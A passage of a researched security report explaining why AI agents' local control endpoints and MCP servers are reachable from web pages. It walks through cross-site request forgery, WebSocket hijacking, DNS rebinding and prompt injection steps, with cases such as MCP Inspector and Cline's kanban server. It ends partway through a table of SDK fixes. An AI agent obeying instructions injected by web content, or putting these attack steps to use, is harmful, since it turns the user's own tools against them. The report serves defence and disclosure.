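# Why AI agent endpoints reachable from web content are a recurring vulnerability class

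## What do browsers stop web pages from doing, and what do they leave to the server?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and opening web pages. Many agents run a small server on the user's computer so that a chat window, code editor or phone app can send them tasks. A control endpoint is an address where such a server accepts commands. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers repeatedly found products in which ordinary web pages could send commands to these endpoints.

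The attacker in these cases controls only a web page, or perhaps just an advertisement on someone else's page. They have no password, no malware on the victim's machine and no access to the victim's network. The victim opens the page while running an agent, and the attacker wants the visit to make the agent, for example, read out a private file or run a program. Whether this works depends partly on the browser and partly on the server that receives the request. Browser makers decided how to divide responsibility for security between the two long before anyone ran an agent at home.

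### Origins and the same-origin policy

A browser tells one website from another by its origin, which is the combination of scheme (such as http or https), host name and port. The port is a number that separates the services running on one machine. Take three addresses:

- `http://example.com/`
- `http://example.com:8080/`
- `http://www.example.com/`

These are three different origins. The first two differ only in port, since an http address means port 80 unless it names another, and the third has a different host name. Changing http to https would also make a different origin. Barth (2011) explains in *The Web Origin Concept*, the internet standard on the subject, that without this separation, someone tampering with the unencrypted version of a site could use it to take over the encrypted one. The rest of the address does not count, so two pages in different folders of one site share an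 origin. Under the same rules, two programs listening on different ports of the same laptop have different origins, and neither shares one with any public website.

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops a page from reading or controlling content from another origin. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives the standard example of a malicious site open in one tab and a bank in another. The policy stops the malicious site from reading or changing the bank's page or cookies. *Same-origin policy*, a page in MDN's reference for web developers, gives an example closer to this report's subject. A company's internal website may have no public address, so an outsider cannot connect to it, but an employee's browser can. The policy stops a malicious page in that browser from reading the internal site and relaying its contents.

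Browsers generally stop a page from reading data from another origin, Barth writes, but they let it send requests there. Blocking every request between origins would break hyperlinks. Forms on one site can also submit to another, and pages routinely load images and scripts from other sites, each of which requires a request. This makes cross-site request forgery possible, in which a page makes the visitor's browser send a request that the receiving site accepts as if the visitor had meant to send it.

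Stopping web pages from reading other origins' responses does a lot to protect a site full of private data. It does much less for a control endpoint, because a command takes effect when it arrives, and an attacker who sends an instruction to delete a folder doesn't need to see the reply. The Fetch standard, from the browser makers' standards group WHATWG, sets out how browsers make requests. In one of its request modes, the browser sends a page's request to another origin as usual, and the server does what the request asked for before the page receives an "opaque" response, whose contents it cannot inspect.

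### CORS and the preflight request

Many legitimate sites need to read data from other origins, such as a shop's page that fetches its prices from a separate data server. Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS) lets a server allow this through headers, the labelled fields sent with every request and response. MDN's *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)* describes the simplest case, in which the browser sends the page's request with a header naming the page's origin. To allow the read, the server includes in its response a header containing either that origin or an asterisk, which means any origin. The browser checks this header and gives the page's script the response if it matches, or an error if it doesn't.

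The browser makes this comparison after the server has handled the request, so CORS in its simple form controls which sites may read the response but doesn't stop the server from acting on the request.

When a script tries to send a request that an HTML form could not have produced, the browser first sends a preflight request, which lists the page's origin and the method and headers the script would use. The browser sends the real request only if the server's reply permits all of these. This protects servers whose developers have never heard of CORS, because those servers will not give the required reply.

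A request skips the preflight if it uses GET, HEAD or POST, sets no headers outside a short list, and declares its body to be plain text or one of the two formats that forms use for their fields and files. Declaring the body as JSON, the format in which most modern services take commands, triggers the preflight. But a page can label a JSON command as plain text, and the browser will send it without a preflight. The server will still read it as a command if it parses the body without checking the declared format.

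MDN explains that browsers leave this opening because forms could submit to any origin before scripts could, so anyone writing a server must already be defending it against forged requests of that kind. The preflight covers requests that older servers may not be defended against. According to the tutorial site Javascript.info, for years no web page could send a DELETE request or a custom header, so the developer of an old server might have assumed that any such request came from a privileged source.

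Both halves depend on the developer knowing that browsers would send requests to the program. That is a reasonable expectation for a website, but someone building a helper program for their own laptop may never have thought of it as a web server. Such a program has no defence against forged form submissions, because its design never included a form. CORS, including its preflight check, does not apply to WebSockets, the lasting two-way connections that many agents use.

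### What the Origin and Host headers tell a server

If the browser sends the request anyway, the server needs some way to judge it. Two request headers help.

The Origin header gives the scheme, host and port of the page that caused the request, but not the path. MDN's *Origin header* classes it as a "forbidden" header, which means that a page's script cannot set or alter it. When a local service receives a command with an unfamiliar website in this field, its developer can be confident that a browser sent it on that website's behalf. But a missing Origin header does not prove that the request came from a trusted program outside the browser, because browsers omit the header from some requests, including cross-origin GETs in the mode that yields opaque responses. In other cases, such as after a redirect across origins, browsers send the value "null". A correct-looking header also proves little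 when the sender is not a browser, since any other program can put whatever it likes there.

The Host header names the host and port to which a request is going. Every HTTP/1.1 request must carry it, and MDN's *Host header* also lists it as a header that scripts can't set. A server can use it to detect requests meant for a different host. If a service on the user's computer receives a request whose Host header names a site on the public internet, the browser is treating the service as part of that site. DNS rebinding causes this mismatch by changing the address behind a host name. Because the browser then sees a single origin, the same-origin policy no longer blocks the attack. Barth lists dependence on the domain name system among the policy's systemic weaknesses. An early proposal for the Origin header, preserved in the bug tracker of WebKit, Safari's browser engine, advised sites "that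 rely only on network connectivity for authentication" to check the Host header as well.

That phrase describes a great many local services. They ask for no password, and the only credential is the ability to connect.

### Loopback, and who counts as local

Programs on one computer can talk to each other through the loopback address, which is usually 127.0.0.1 and is also called localhost. Traffic to it stays inside the machine and, according to a draft from the internet standards body IETF, "can not legitimately appear on any network anywhere". This rule is older than the web browser. The October 1989 requirements for internet hosts already barred loopback addresses from appearing outside a host, according to a mailing-list post, *History of 127/8 as localhost/loopback addresses*.

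Making a service listen only on loopback is good practice because it prevents other computers from connecting to it directly. Listening on every network interface is far worse, since anyone on the same café wifi could try to connect. But developers tend to wrongly assume that a service only their machine can reach is one only their own programs can reach.

A service cannot assume that a connection from its own machine comes from its user. On a shared computer, it may come from another user, and even on a personal laptop, it may come from a website, because browsers download and run strangers' code. When a script on a web page requests a connection to 127.0.0.1, the browser makes it, although some browsers have recently begun to ask the user's permission first for some kinds of connection. The service then sees a caller at 127.0.0.1. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026),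 an analysis for the company Oasis Security, explains that the web's security model treats this caller as a remote, untrusted site, while at the network layer the connection looks identical to one from the user's own command-line tool. A service that checks only the network address, and not the Origin header, cannot tell the two apart.

### Agents, control endpoints and MCP

Local services had this weakness before AI agents existed, but a caller can do more through an agent. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that Peter Steinberger released in January 2026, has a control endpoint called a gateway that listens on loopback. According to Luz, a client with administrator rights can, for example, send the agent a prompt, read its past conversations, change its configuration, add scheduled jobs and dispatch commands to the user's other connected devices. It can also send messages through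 the user's chat accounts. The gateway is designed to offer all of these functions, while an ordinary helper program might expose one or two.

Other agents get their abilities from separate programs, and much of that traffic now runs over MCP. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes the protocol as an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources. An MCP server offers tools, such as a weather lookup or a database query, and the AI application calls them as the client. The protocol defines two standard transports for messages. With stdio, the Model Context Protocol documentation explains, the client launches the server as a subprocess and the two exchange text through standard input and output. This transport uses no port, so a web page has nothing to connect to. With Streamable HTTP, the server runs as an independent process and takes requests at a web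 address, which may be on a remote machine or the user's own.

Local MCP servers typically use stdio and remote ones use HTTP, according to Google Cloud's *MCP server overview*. MCP would add little to the problem if all developers followed that pattern, but some run HTTP servers locally. Mondoo's *GHSA 9h52 p55h vw2f*, a security notice about the protocol's Python toolkit, warns that a malicious website could send requests to certain unauthenticated local HTTP servers. Servers using stdio were unaffected.

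The current rules in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) require servers to validate the Origin header and to reject a request in which it is present and invalid. They also recommend, with "should" rather than "must", that local servers listen only on loopback and that all servers authenticate their callers. A local MCP server can therefore meet every requirement on that list and still accept commands from any caller that sends no Origin header.

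### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

So far the page has had to send a request itself, but an attacker can also use prompt injection, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner define as an agent misinterpreting data as additional instructions. For example, a user asks an agent to summarize a web page that contains a sentence telling the agent to do something else. The model receives the request and the page as one run of text and acts on the sentence. The attacker needs no script. If the agent opens web pages by itself and can also reach local services, it can send the attacker's command to a control endpoint.

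A browser that forwards a stranger's request and an agent that follows a stranger's instructions can both be confused deputies, programs misled into using their own permissions on someone else's behalf. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run, was stored in a system directory called SYSX. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to SYSX so that it could keep a file of statistics on its own use there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

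No part had malfunctioned. The compiler wrote to the billing file for a user who had no right to do so, using a permission it held for another purpose. Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters", the user who runs it and the operators who licensed it, and had no way to indicate whose authority it was using when it opened a file. He finds the obvious fixes inadequate. Refusing every file in SYSX would have blocked users with legitimate reasons to write there, and refusing the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a single token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user who could not write to the billing file would have had no such token to give the compiler.

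The browser fits this pattern fairly well. The page supplies the address, as the user supplied the file name, and the browser supplies the ability to connect to loopback, which it has because it runs on the user's machine. Barth makes a related criticism of the same-origin policy, which grants content authority based on where it came from, separately from what it can name. Unlike Hardy's compiler, though, the browser can indicate on whose behalf it is acting, through the Origin header, which a local service can read when it is present. An agent that acts on an instruction from a web page attaches no such label to the command it sends.

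The hypothesis to test is that web content keeps reaching agents' control endpoints because developers grant authority to anything that connects from the user's own machine, even though browsers and browsing agents run on that machine and act on content from strangers. If the problem is structural in this way, fixing one route at a time will leave others open until services check who is calling and on whose behalf. The competing explanation is that agent software is young and its developers are making well-known mistakes that they will soon learn to avoid.

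## How can a web page send commands to a program on the visitor's own computer?

Suppose a program on a laptop listens on port 9000 of the loopback address, requires no password and carries out any command it receives. An attacker who gets the laptop's owner to open a web page can send the program commands in four main ways.

### Sending a command without reading the reply

The simplest attack is cross-site request forgery aimed at the visitor's own machine.

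1. The attacker's page contains an image, a form or a script that points to port 9000 on the visitor's computer.
2. The browser notes that the page and the program have different origins. If an HTML form could have produced the same request, the browser sends it without a preflight.
3. The program receives a request from 127.0.0.1. If the page submitted a form by POST, the Origin header names the attacker's site. If the page loaded an image, the browser usually leaves that header out. The program checks nothing about the sender and runs the command.
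4. The browser receives the program's reply and keeps it from the page, but the command has already taken effect.

*Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* (Jackson, Barth and colleagues, 2008) calls this kind of access "send-only". The attacker has to know in advance which port the program uses and what its commands look like, which is easy to find out for a product that anyone can download. The attacker also can't directly see whether the command worked. But browsers let a page read the height and width of an image from another origin, so a program that replies with images can leak information through their size.

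Some developers of local programs knew about this attack and defended against it with a secret code. The file-sharing program Transmission, as Ormandy (2018) describes in *transmission*, a post to a security mailing list, refuses a client's first request and puts a random session code in the refusal. It then obeys only requests that repeat the code in a custom header. A page on another site can't read the code, and a script that tries to add the header triggers a preflight, which Transmission doesn't approve. This defence works as long as the browser treats the page and the program as separate origins.

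### Opening a WebSocket

Many programs communicate with their own interface over a WebSocket, because it lets either side send a message at any time. An attacker's page can also open a WebSocket to the program, an attack called cross-site WebSocket hijacking.

1. A script on the attacker's page asks the browser to open a WebSocket to port 9000 on the visitor's computer.
2. The browser sends an HTTP request that asks the program to upgrade the connection to a WebSocket. It adds an Origin header with the name of the attacker's site. Since CORS doesn't apply to WebSockets, it sends no preflight and doesn't look for permission in the reply.
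3. The program receives the upgrade request. If it accepts without comparing the Origin header against a list of sites it trusts, the connection opens.
4. The page and the program can now exchange messages for as long as the page stays open.

An attacker gains much more from a WebSocket connection than from a forged form submission, because the page can read the program's replies and use them to choose its next command. The browser includes the page's origin in the connection request, which would expose the attack, but only the server can act on it, and Luz writes that most WebSocket servers don't.

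Luz gives no figures for that, but *Local Server Security Best Practices* lists several popular tools for building websites that have had the flaw: Vite, Vitest, Parcel, webpack-dev-server and Next.js. Such tools run a server on the developer's computer and update a preview of the site whenever the developer edits a file. In the attack the guide describes, the developer saves a file, the tool sends the new source code over its WebSocket, and a hostile page connected to the same server receives a copy.

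According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing of published vulnerabilities, any website could send requests to Vite's development server and read the responses, partly because of the server's default CORS settings and partly because it did not check the Origin header on WebSocket connections. The project fixed both problems in January 2025. People who write tools like Vite work on web software for a living, so ignorance of how browsers behave can't be the whole explanation.

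### DNS rebinding

Transmission's session code fails if an attacker can make the browser treat the page and the local program as one origin. DNS rebinding does this by exploiting the domain name system (DNS), which translates host names into numerical addresses.

Each DNS answer has a time to live (TTL), which is how long a computer may reuse the answer before asking again. The owner of a domain decides which addresses its DNS server returns, and can return 127.0.0.1. The origin stays the same when the address behind a host name changes.

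Say that the attacker owns the domain attacker.example and has a web server at the public address 203.0.113.10.

1. The visitor's browser loads a page from `http://demo.attacker.example:9000/`. To find the server, it looks up the host name, and the attacker's DNS server answers 203.0.113.10 with a TTL of one second.
2. The browser fetches the page from the attacker's web server. The attacker has set that server to use port 9000 as well, because the page's port has to match the local program's.
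3. A script on the page waits for the DNS answer to expire and then makes a second request to the same host name and port. The browser looks up the name again. This time, the attacker's DNS server answers 127.0.0.1.
4. The browser compares the origin of the page with the origin of the new request and finds them identical. It therefore sends no preflight, lets the script add custom headers and will let it read the reply.
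5. The browser connects to port 9000 on the visitor's own computer. The program there receives a request from 127.0.0.1 with `demo.attacker.example:9000` in the Host header. If it ignores that header, it runs the command, and the script reads the result.

The attacker owns the domain, so they don't need to break into anyone's DNS server. Jackson and colleagues point out that DNSSEC, which signs DNS records so that others can't forge them, doesn't help because the attacker can legitimately sign both answers.

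The program can still detect the attack by checking the Host header for names like demo.attacker.example, which its real users would have no reason to use. Computest (2019), a security company, calls this check the proper way to prevent the attack.

The Origin header is a less reliable sign. Browsers leave it out of same-origin GET requests, and on a POST request it would read `http://demo.attacker.example:9000`. A program that checks this value against a list of trusted origins will refuse the request, but one that only checks whether the Origin and Host headers agree will accept it, because both contain the attacker's host name.

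GitHub's *DNS rebinding attacks explained* notes that the attacker's page also can't use the cookie the visitor received when logging in to the local program, because browsers store cookies by host name. The request therefore arrives without the visitor's login, and the attack fails if the program requires a login for everything sensitive.

HTTPS on the local program stops the attack before any command arrives. An HTTPS server has to present a certificate for the host name the browser requests. After the switch to 127.0.0.1, the browser connects to the local program, which has no certificate for demo.attacker.example, so the browser drops the connection. The attacker can obtain a valid certificate for that name, but can install it only on their own machine at 203.0.113.10. Serving the first page over plain HTTP doesn't help the attacker either, because HTTP and HTTPS addresses count as different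 origins.

HTTPS is a strong obstacle to DNS rebinding, but there is a known exception. Defion Security's *DNS rebinding for HTTPS* (research that Computest posted in 2019) describes an attack that abuses session resumption, which lets a browser and a server continue an earlier encrypted session. A program that uses HTTPS should therefore still check the Host header.

In practice, the timing is less predictable than in the example, because browsers, operating systems and DNS servers all keep copies of DNS answers, sometimes for longer than the TTL allows. GitHub writes that people often regard the attack as unreliable for this reason and don't take it seriously, although public tools now automate it. A companion article, GitHub's *Localhost dangers*, says that rebinding flaws reported by the company's security researchers commonly go unfixed and that only the most popular projects have checks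 in place. Automated security scanners don't look for the problem because they would raise too many false alarms. The article adds that many new AI projects lack the basic protections.

Rebinding can also turn a minor local bug into one that any website can exploit. GitHub's example is Deluge, a file-sharing program with an optional web interface. The interface required a login except at one address, which served the scripts for its pages. A flaw at that address let a request reach almost any file on the computer, provided Deluge recognised the file's type. When the interface was open only to the local machine, an outsider could not send such a request directly, but a web page could have sent one through rebinding.

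Deluge's login should have made rebinding harmless, but it didn't cover the address with the file flaw. The attacker's first target would have been a configuration file containing a list of login sessions and a hash of the administrator's password (a scrambled form from which an attacker can recover a weak password by guessing). With a recovered password or a still-valid session, the attacker could have logged in and installed a malicious plug-in. Deluge fixed the file flaw in version 2.2.0.

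### A check that accepts the wrong site

Some programs check where a request comes from but get the comparison wrong. A recent case is Jupyter Server, the program behind the notebooks in which many scientists and programmers write and run code. Its administrator can supply a pattern for the origins to trust. NVD's *CVE-2026-40110* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains how this check failed when the pattern was meant to allow only trusted.example.com.

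1. An attacker who owns evil.com creates the host name `trusted.example.com.evil.com`. The owner of a domain can put any words in front of it, so this requires no access to example.com.
2. The visitor opens a page at that host name, and a script on it sends a request to the visitor's Jupyter Server. The browser sees two different origins and adds an Origin header with the attacker's full host name.
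3. Jupyter Server compares the header with the pattern by means of a Python function, `re.match()`, which starts at the first character but doesn't require the pattern to cover the whole text. The beginning matches, and the function ignores the `.evil.com` at the end.
4. The server replies with CORS headers that permit the attacker's origin, so the browser hands the reply to the attacker's script.

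The browser correctly reports the origin and follows the server's instructions. The mistake is entirely in the third step, and the developers fixed it in version 2.18.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-6657* (2026), a second record of the same flaw, dates it to version 1.12.0 and shows that the faulty comparison also decided which sites could open WebSockets, so one error opened two routes. Only servers whose administrators had set such a pattern were vulnerable, and the record rates the severity as medium.

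GitHub's researchers say that CORS problems are among the most common vulnerabilities they find, and the errors tend to be as small as Jupyter's. The website of Tamagui, a toolkit for building user interfaces, accepted any origin that ended in "stripe.com", presumably to work with the payment company Stripe. Anyone could have registered attackerstripe.com and passed the test. Another project accepted any origin that began with "https://localhost", which let in localhost.attacker.com. If an administrator had followed a link to such a site, the attacker could have created an account on the system.

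Developers also sometimes add "null" to the list of trusted origins because browsers send that value for pages opened from a file. Browsers also send it for pages in a sandboxed frame, which is isolated from the page around it, so an attacker can pass the check by loading a page in such a frame.

The broadest mistake is to allow every origin. GitHub found this mistake in Cognita, a project for testing systems in which a language model answers questions from a collection of documents. Its developers had configured FastAPI, a Python toolkit for web services, to allow all origins and credentials such as cookies. Browsers refuse to send credentials to a server that answers with an asterisk for "any origin". But FastAPI copied the caller's own origin into its reply, which the browser accepts as specific permission.

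Cognita had no login, so any website could send it any request. One of its functions let the sender write a file anywhere, and the server reloaded itself whenever its files changed. Together, these let a web page run code on the server.

Browsers have made some of these mistakes less dangerous. Chrome now withholds most cookies from requests that other sites trigger, and GitHub considers faulty CORS rules useless to attackers in most scenarios in Chrome, though Firefox and Safari remain more exposed. Withholding cookies protects programs that rely on a login cookie, but not a program like Cognita, which acts on requests that have no cookie.

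### Attacks on local programs before AI agents

Jackson and colleagues trace DNS rebinding to 1996, when researchers used it against Java, which ran small programs called applets inside web pages. The attacker's DNS server gave two addresses in a single answer, the attacker's own and the target's, and Java let the applet connect to either. Java's developers then restricted each applet to connecting to the address it had come from. In 2001, researchers described the version with a short TTL. Browsers came to rely on "pinning", keeping the first address for a fixed time regardless of the TTL.

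By 2007, pinning no longer worked well. Internet Explorer 7 kept an address for 30 minutes, but if the DNS answer had listed two addresses and the first server stopped responding, it switched to the other within a second. Plug-ins such as Java and Flash weakened pinning further. The browser and Java each kept their own record of addresses, so an attacker could make the browser use one machine's address and Java use another's. Stricter pinning would also have blocked some legitimate connections. Some companies, for example, give a server one address inside the office and another outside, so employees would lose access to it when they joined the company network from home.

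To find out how much an attack would cost, Jackson and colleagues ran an ad over three nights in April 2007, at $10 a day. The ad used Flash and rebinding to fetch a document from a server in their own laboratory. It succeeded on 30,636 of 50,951 showings, or about 60 percent, and viewers didn't have to click anything. The researchers calculated that an attacker could temporarily use 100,000 internet addresses for less than $100.

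The requests in this experiment went to a server that the researchers had set up to receive them. The result therefore shows how easily a page can use a visitor's connection, but not how many programs on visitors' computers would have carried out a command. The paper does discuss attacks on the user's own machine, and warns that they "originate from localhost and so bypass software firewalls".

The researchers proposed fixes at three layers. Stanford Security Lab's *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* (2007) records how quickly the first two arrived after the laboratory notified vendors in April 2007:

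- In the plug-ins, Sun fixed Java in October and Adobe fixed Flash in December.
- In DNS software, the laboratory released a filter called dnswall in August, and a patch for the widely used program dnsmasq followed in October. Both remove private addresses from DNS answers, so that a public host name can't lead to a machine on the local network.

The third fix was for each server to check the Host header. Each server's developers had to add this check themselves, whereas a few companies could repair the plug-ins for nearly everyone. Jackson and colleagues also noted that the check is difficult for some devices, such as home routers, which have no record of their own host name. It is easier for a program that listens only on loopback, because its legitimate users will nearly always address it as localhost or 127.0.0.1.

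A decade later, Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, found two well-known programs that didn't check the Host header. One was Transmission. Its session code didn't stop rebinding, because a page that shares the program's origin can read the code and set the custom header. The attacker could then change Transmission's settings so that it ran a program of their choice. Ormandy confirmed that the attack worked in Chrome and Firefox on Windows and Linux. He had written a patch by 1 December 2017 and made the flaw public on 11 January 2018. The fix makes Transmission's server check the Host header against a list of permitted names.

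The other was the Update Agent that Blizzard, the maker of *World of Warcraft*, installed with its PC games. Exploit-DB's *Blizzard Update Agent* (2018) reproduces Ormandy's report. The agent listened on port 1120 for commands to install, remove or update software. It required a token with nearly every command, but anyone could get the token by sending a request to one address. As with Transmission, the developers had relied on the browser to stop other sites from reading the reply.

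TechTarget's *Blizzard security flaw should put game developers on notice* reports that Ormandy notified Blizzard in December and that the company later stopped answering him. He then noticed an update that checked requests against a blacklist of programs, assumed it was a silent fix and published his findings. Blizzard replied that the blacklist was old code and had never been meant as the solution. It soon released version 2.13.8, which accepts only requests with an approved Host header. Blizzard had 42 million monthly users, not all of whom played on a PC. TechTarget found that the 500 million Ormandy had cited covered Blizzard's whole parent company.

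In 2019, a simpler flaw in Zoom's Mac software let any website put a visitor into a video call (The Register, 2019). The software installed a web server on port 19421 that opened the Zoom app when the user clicked on a meeting link. Zoom's web page loaded an image from this server and used the image's size to determine what had happened. Zoom was deliberately using a gap in the same-origin policy, which lets a page measure images from other sites. The server did not restrict the function to Zoom's own pages.

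Jonathan Leitschuh, who discovered the Zoom flaw, needed only one image element to put a visitor into a call in his demonstration, *Simplest example of the Zoom exploit*. The call could start with the camera on unless the user had changed a setting. The security company Rapid7 (2019) noted that nobody had shown a way to run arbitrary code through the flaw, although the title of Leitschuh's article suggested this might be possible.

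Zoom removed the server in an update on 9 July 2019, the day after Leitschuh published. On 10 July, Apple deleted it from Macs using the operating system's malware removal tool. According to Sophos (2019), Apple wanted to protect people who hadn't installed Zoom's update or had already deleted the app. ICANN's *Zoom*, a message to one of the organisation's mailing lists, records that a second Zoom update on 14 July dealt with the camera setting.

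Browser makers began restricting requests from public websites to local addresses such as 127.0.0.1, but they overlooked 0.0.0.0. Although this address isn't supposed to identify any destination, on Linux and macOS a connection to it reaches the user's own computer. APNIC's *State of DNS rebinding in 2023* (2023) describes how an attacker could use it to get past Chrome's restrictions. Chrome's developers received a bug report about this in February 2022.

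The problem became widely known only in August 2024, through the report "0.0.0.0 Day: Exploiting Localhost APIs From the Browser". Ullrich (2024) recommended the report that same month in *Same Origin, CORS, DNS Rebinding and Localhost*. The gap was in the browser's own restrictions, and GitHub's June 2025 explanation of DNS rebinding still lists 0.0.0.0 as a way around them on Linux and macOS.

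## Why do agent tools open local ports, and why did unrelated tools share the same flaw?

Transmission, Blizzard's Update Agent and Zoom's helper each opened a port so that a web page or another program could send them a few specific commands. Developers of agent software open ports for the same reason. Programs on the same computer need a way to exchange messages, and a web page has to use a network connection because browsers give ordinary pages no other way to reach a local program.

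### What the ports are for

The simplest reason for an agent tool to open a local port is to serve a dashboard. Building the dashboard as a web page saves the tool's developer from writing a separate desktop app for each operating system. Cline, an open-source coding assistant that runs from the command line, has a feature called kanban that starts a server on the user's computer and shows the agent's tasks on a board in the browser. *Hijacking the Agent* (Layani, 2026) explains that the server let anyone who connected watch the tasks, type into the agent's terminal and stop its work.

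An agent running in a terminal and a plug-in running in a code editor are separate programs, so one often listens on a local port for the other to connect. The connection typically carries the names of open files, the text the user has selected and the edits the agent proposes, and anyone else who connects can request the same information. Companion apps on a phone or desktop also need somewhere to connect. OpenClaw's gateway handles these connections, among other things, so a caller there can direct the agent and reach the user's other devices.

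MCP servers that use HTTP also open ports. They can handle several clients at once, while a server that uses stdio serves only the application that launched it. A caller can list the server's tools and use any of them. DaleSeo (2026) notes in *DNS rebinding vulnerability in rmcp Streamable HTTP server transport* that these tools often include file access, browser control and a shell (a program that runs typed commands), and that the servers often have all the user's privileges.

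Some MCP servers are built to operate a browser or the whole screen. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports examples that let a caller open pages, take screenshots, move the mouse and press keys without checking who the caller is. Because the clicks happen in a real user interface, a caller can also click through confirmation dialogs meant for a human.

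Finally, developers need debugging tools to try out an MCP server by hand. Such a tool may have to start the server before testing it, so its control endpoint accepts requests to launch programs.

With older services such as Transmission and Deluge, an attacker usually had to turn a limited function into a more harmful one. An agent or a debugging tool already runs commands as part of its normal work. With an agent, the attacker may not even need to learn a command format, because it accepts instructions in plain English.

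Jupyter Server is an exception among the older programs because it also exists to run whatever code its client sends. By default, it requires the client to present a secret session token. The two agent tools described next had no such requirement.

### MCP Inspector

MCP Inspector is Anthropic's tool for testing and debugging MCP servers. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes its two parts, a web page where the developer tries out the server's functions and a local proxy program that passes the page's requests to the server.

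The Inspector uses a proxy because a web page can't write to another program's standard input, which is how a client talks to a stdio server. The proxy has to launch the stdio server a developer wants to test, so it accepted requests that named a program to run and its arguments. Before version 0.14.1, it did not check whether these requests came from the Inspector's own page.

Lumelsky, a researcher at the security company Oligo, demonstrated an attack on the default setup:

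1. A developer follows the official quickstart guide for the Python library. The guide's command for testing a server also starts the Inspector, whose proxy listens on port 6277.
2. The developer opens a web page, such as a blog post about MCP, that contains the attacker's script.
3. The script sends one request to port 6277, naming the program the attacker wants to run. Lumelsky addressed it to 0.0.0.0, the address that browser makers had overlooked in their restrictions, and showed that DNS rebinding also worked.
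4. The proxy launches the program on the developer's machine. The script has no need to read the reply.

The Inspector opened a port to a server that had none, and a caller could use that port to start any program on the computer, even one unrelated to MCP.

The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, scored 9.4 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale. Tenable, another security company, says the Inspector is downloaded more than 38,000 times a week. Lumelsky reported the flaw to Anthropic on 18 April 2025 and learned that someone else had already reported it, on 26 March. GitLab credits Rémy Marot of Tenable with the discovery.

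Anthropic fixed the proxy by making it require a session token, which Lumelsky compares to Jupyter's, and check the Origin and Host headers. Either measure would have stopped the request in his demonstration. The header checks block requests from untrusted web pages, while the token also keeps out non-browser programs, which can set any headers they like. This mattered because Oligo found copies of the Inspector that anyone on the internet could connect to directly.

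### Cline's kanban server

Almost a year after Lumelsky's post, Layani of Oasis Security described a similar flaw in Cline's kanban server. The two tools do different jobs, and the Inspector attack uses an ordinary HTTP request while the Cline attack uses WebSockets, but both servers trusted anything that connected from the same computer.

The kanban server listened on port 3484 of the loopback address and offered three WebSocket endpoints. The first streamed the state of the developer's projects, the second carried text to and from the agent's terminal, and the third accepted commands such as stopping a task. None of them checked the Origin header or asked for a password or token. Layani explains how a web page could use them together:

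1. The page connects to the state stream. The server immediately sends a snapshot that includes file paths, task descriptions, the names of code branches and the developer's chat with the agent. It then sends updates as the developer works.
2. When the agent is working on a task, these updates contain the identifiers of its session.
3. The page connects to the terminal endpoint, gives those identifiers, and sends an instruction followed by the code for the Enter key.
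4. The agent receives the instruction as if the developer had typed it, and runs the command the attacker asked for.

Cline normally carried out the fourth step without asking the developer, because a setting that bypasses permission requests was on by default. Turning it off would have let the developer check commands before they ran, but the page could still have read the state stream whenever the server was running. The page could take over the terminal only during a task.

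The developer would probably not have noticed. The server did not log the Origin header, so nobody could tell from its logs that a website had connected. The injected text appeared in the terminal alongside the developer's own. In security software that monitors for suspicious programs, the attack would have appeared as the agent starting a command, which agents do routinely.

Oasis rated the flaw 9.7, while the public advisory, OSV's *GHSA-5c57-rqjx-35g2* (2026), rates it 9.6. The sources also disagree about the fix, which matters more. Layani, who examined version 0.1.59 of the kanban package, writes in *Cross the Cline* (2026), a shorter post from 7 May, that version 0.1.66 solved the problem. But OSV's *CVE-2026-44211* (2026), a record from 1 June, lists no patch, so someone who relied on it alone would not have known that an update existed. It also lists the affected versions as 2.13.0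 and earlier, which doesn't fit a package still at 0.1. That number may belong to the Cline command-line tool, which uses the package.

CraftedSignal, a feed of security notices, also lists a cross-site WebSocket hijacking flaw in another Cline product, the Hub dashboard. According to the listing, the dashboard did not validate Origin headers and skipped authorisation when the user had not configured a secret. If the listing is right, two separate Cline interfaces had the same flaw.

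Layani concludes that the risk is systemic because developers working independently keep assuming that browsers stop web pages from reaching the loopback address. Oasis has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since it sells software for controlling what agents can access. But developers could have avoided the mistake by following published advice, as Layani points out that the WebSocket standard already recommends that servers validate the Origin header.

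### The MCP rule and the libraries that left it out

The Model Context Protocol (2025) had a stronger rule by its revision of 26 March 2025, which required servers using Streamable HTTP to validate the Origin header on every incoming connection, with "MUST" rather than "SHOULD". By coincidence, Anthropic received the first report about the Inspector on the same day.

Most developers use a software development kit (SDK) for the network code of an MCP server, and the MCP project maintains official SDKs for several programming languages. If an SDK checks the headers by default, every server built with it inherits the check. For months, the official SDKs either had no such check or left it switched off.

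GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025), on the TypeScript library, and *CVE-2025-66416* (2025), on the Python library, describe nearly identical conditions for an attack. A server was exposed if it ran on localhost, used an HTTP transport, had no authentication and kept the library's default settings. A malicious website could then use DNS rebinding to call the server's tools and read its data. Four months later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026) gave the same conditions for the Go library. All three flaws scored 8.1.

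The Java library had no Origin check, which GitHub's *GHSA-8JXR-PR72-R468* (2026) calls a "violation of the MCP specification". DaleSeo's notice reports that the Rust library did not check the Host header.

| Official library | Notice published | Fixed in version | Protection after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 2 December 2025 | 1.24.0 | On by default on localhost, for servers built with the library's helper function |
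| Python | 2 December 2025 | 1.23.0 | On by default on localhost, for servers built with FastMCP, the library's simpler interface |
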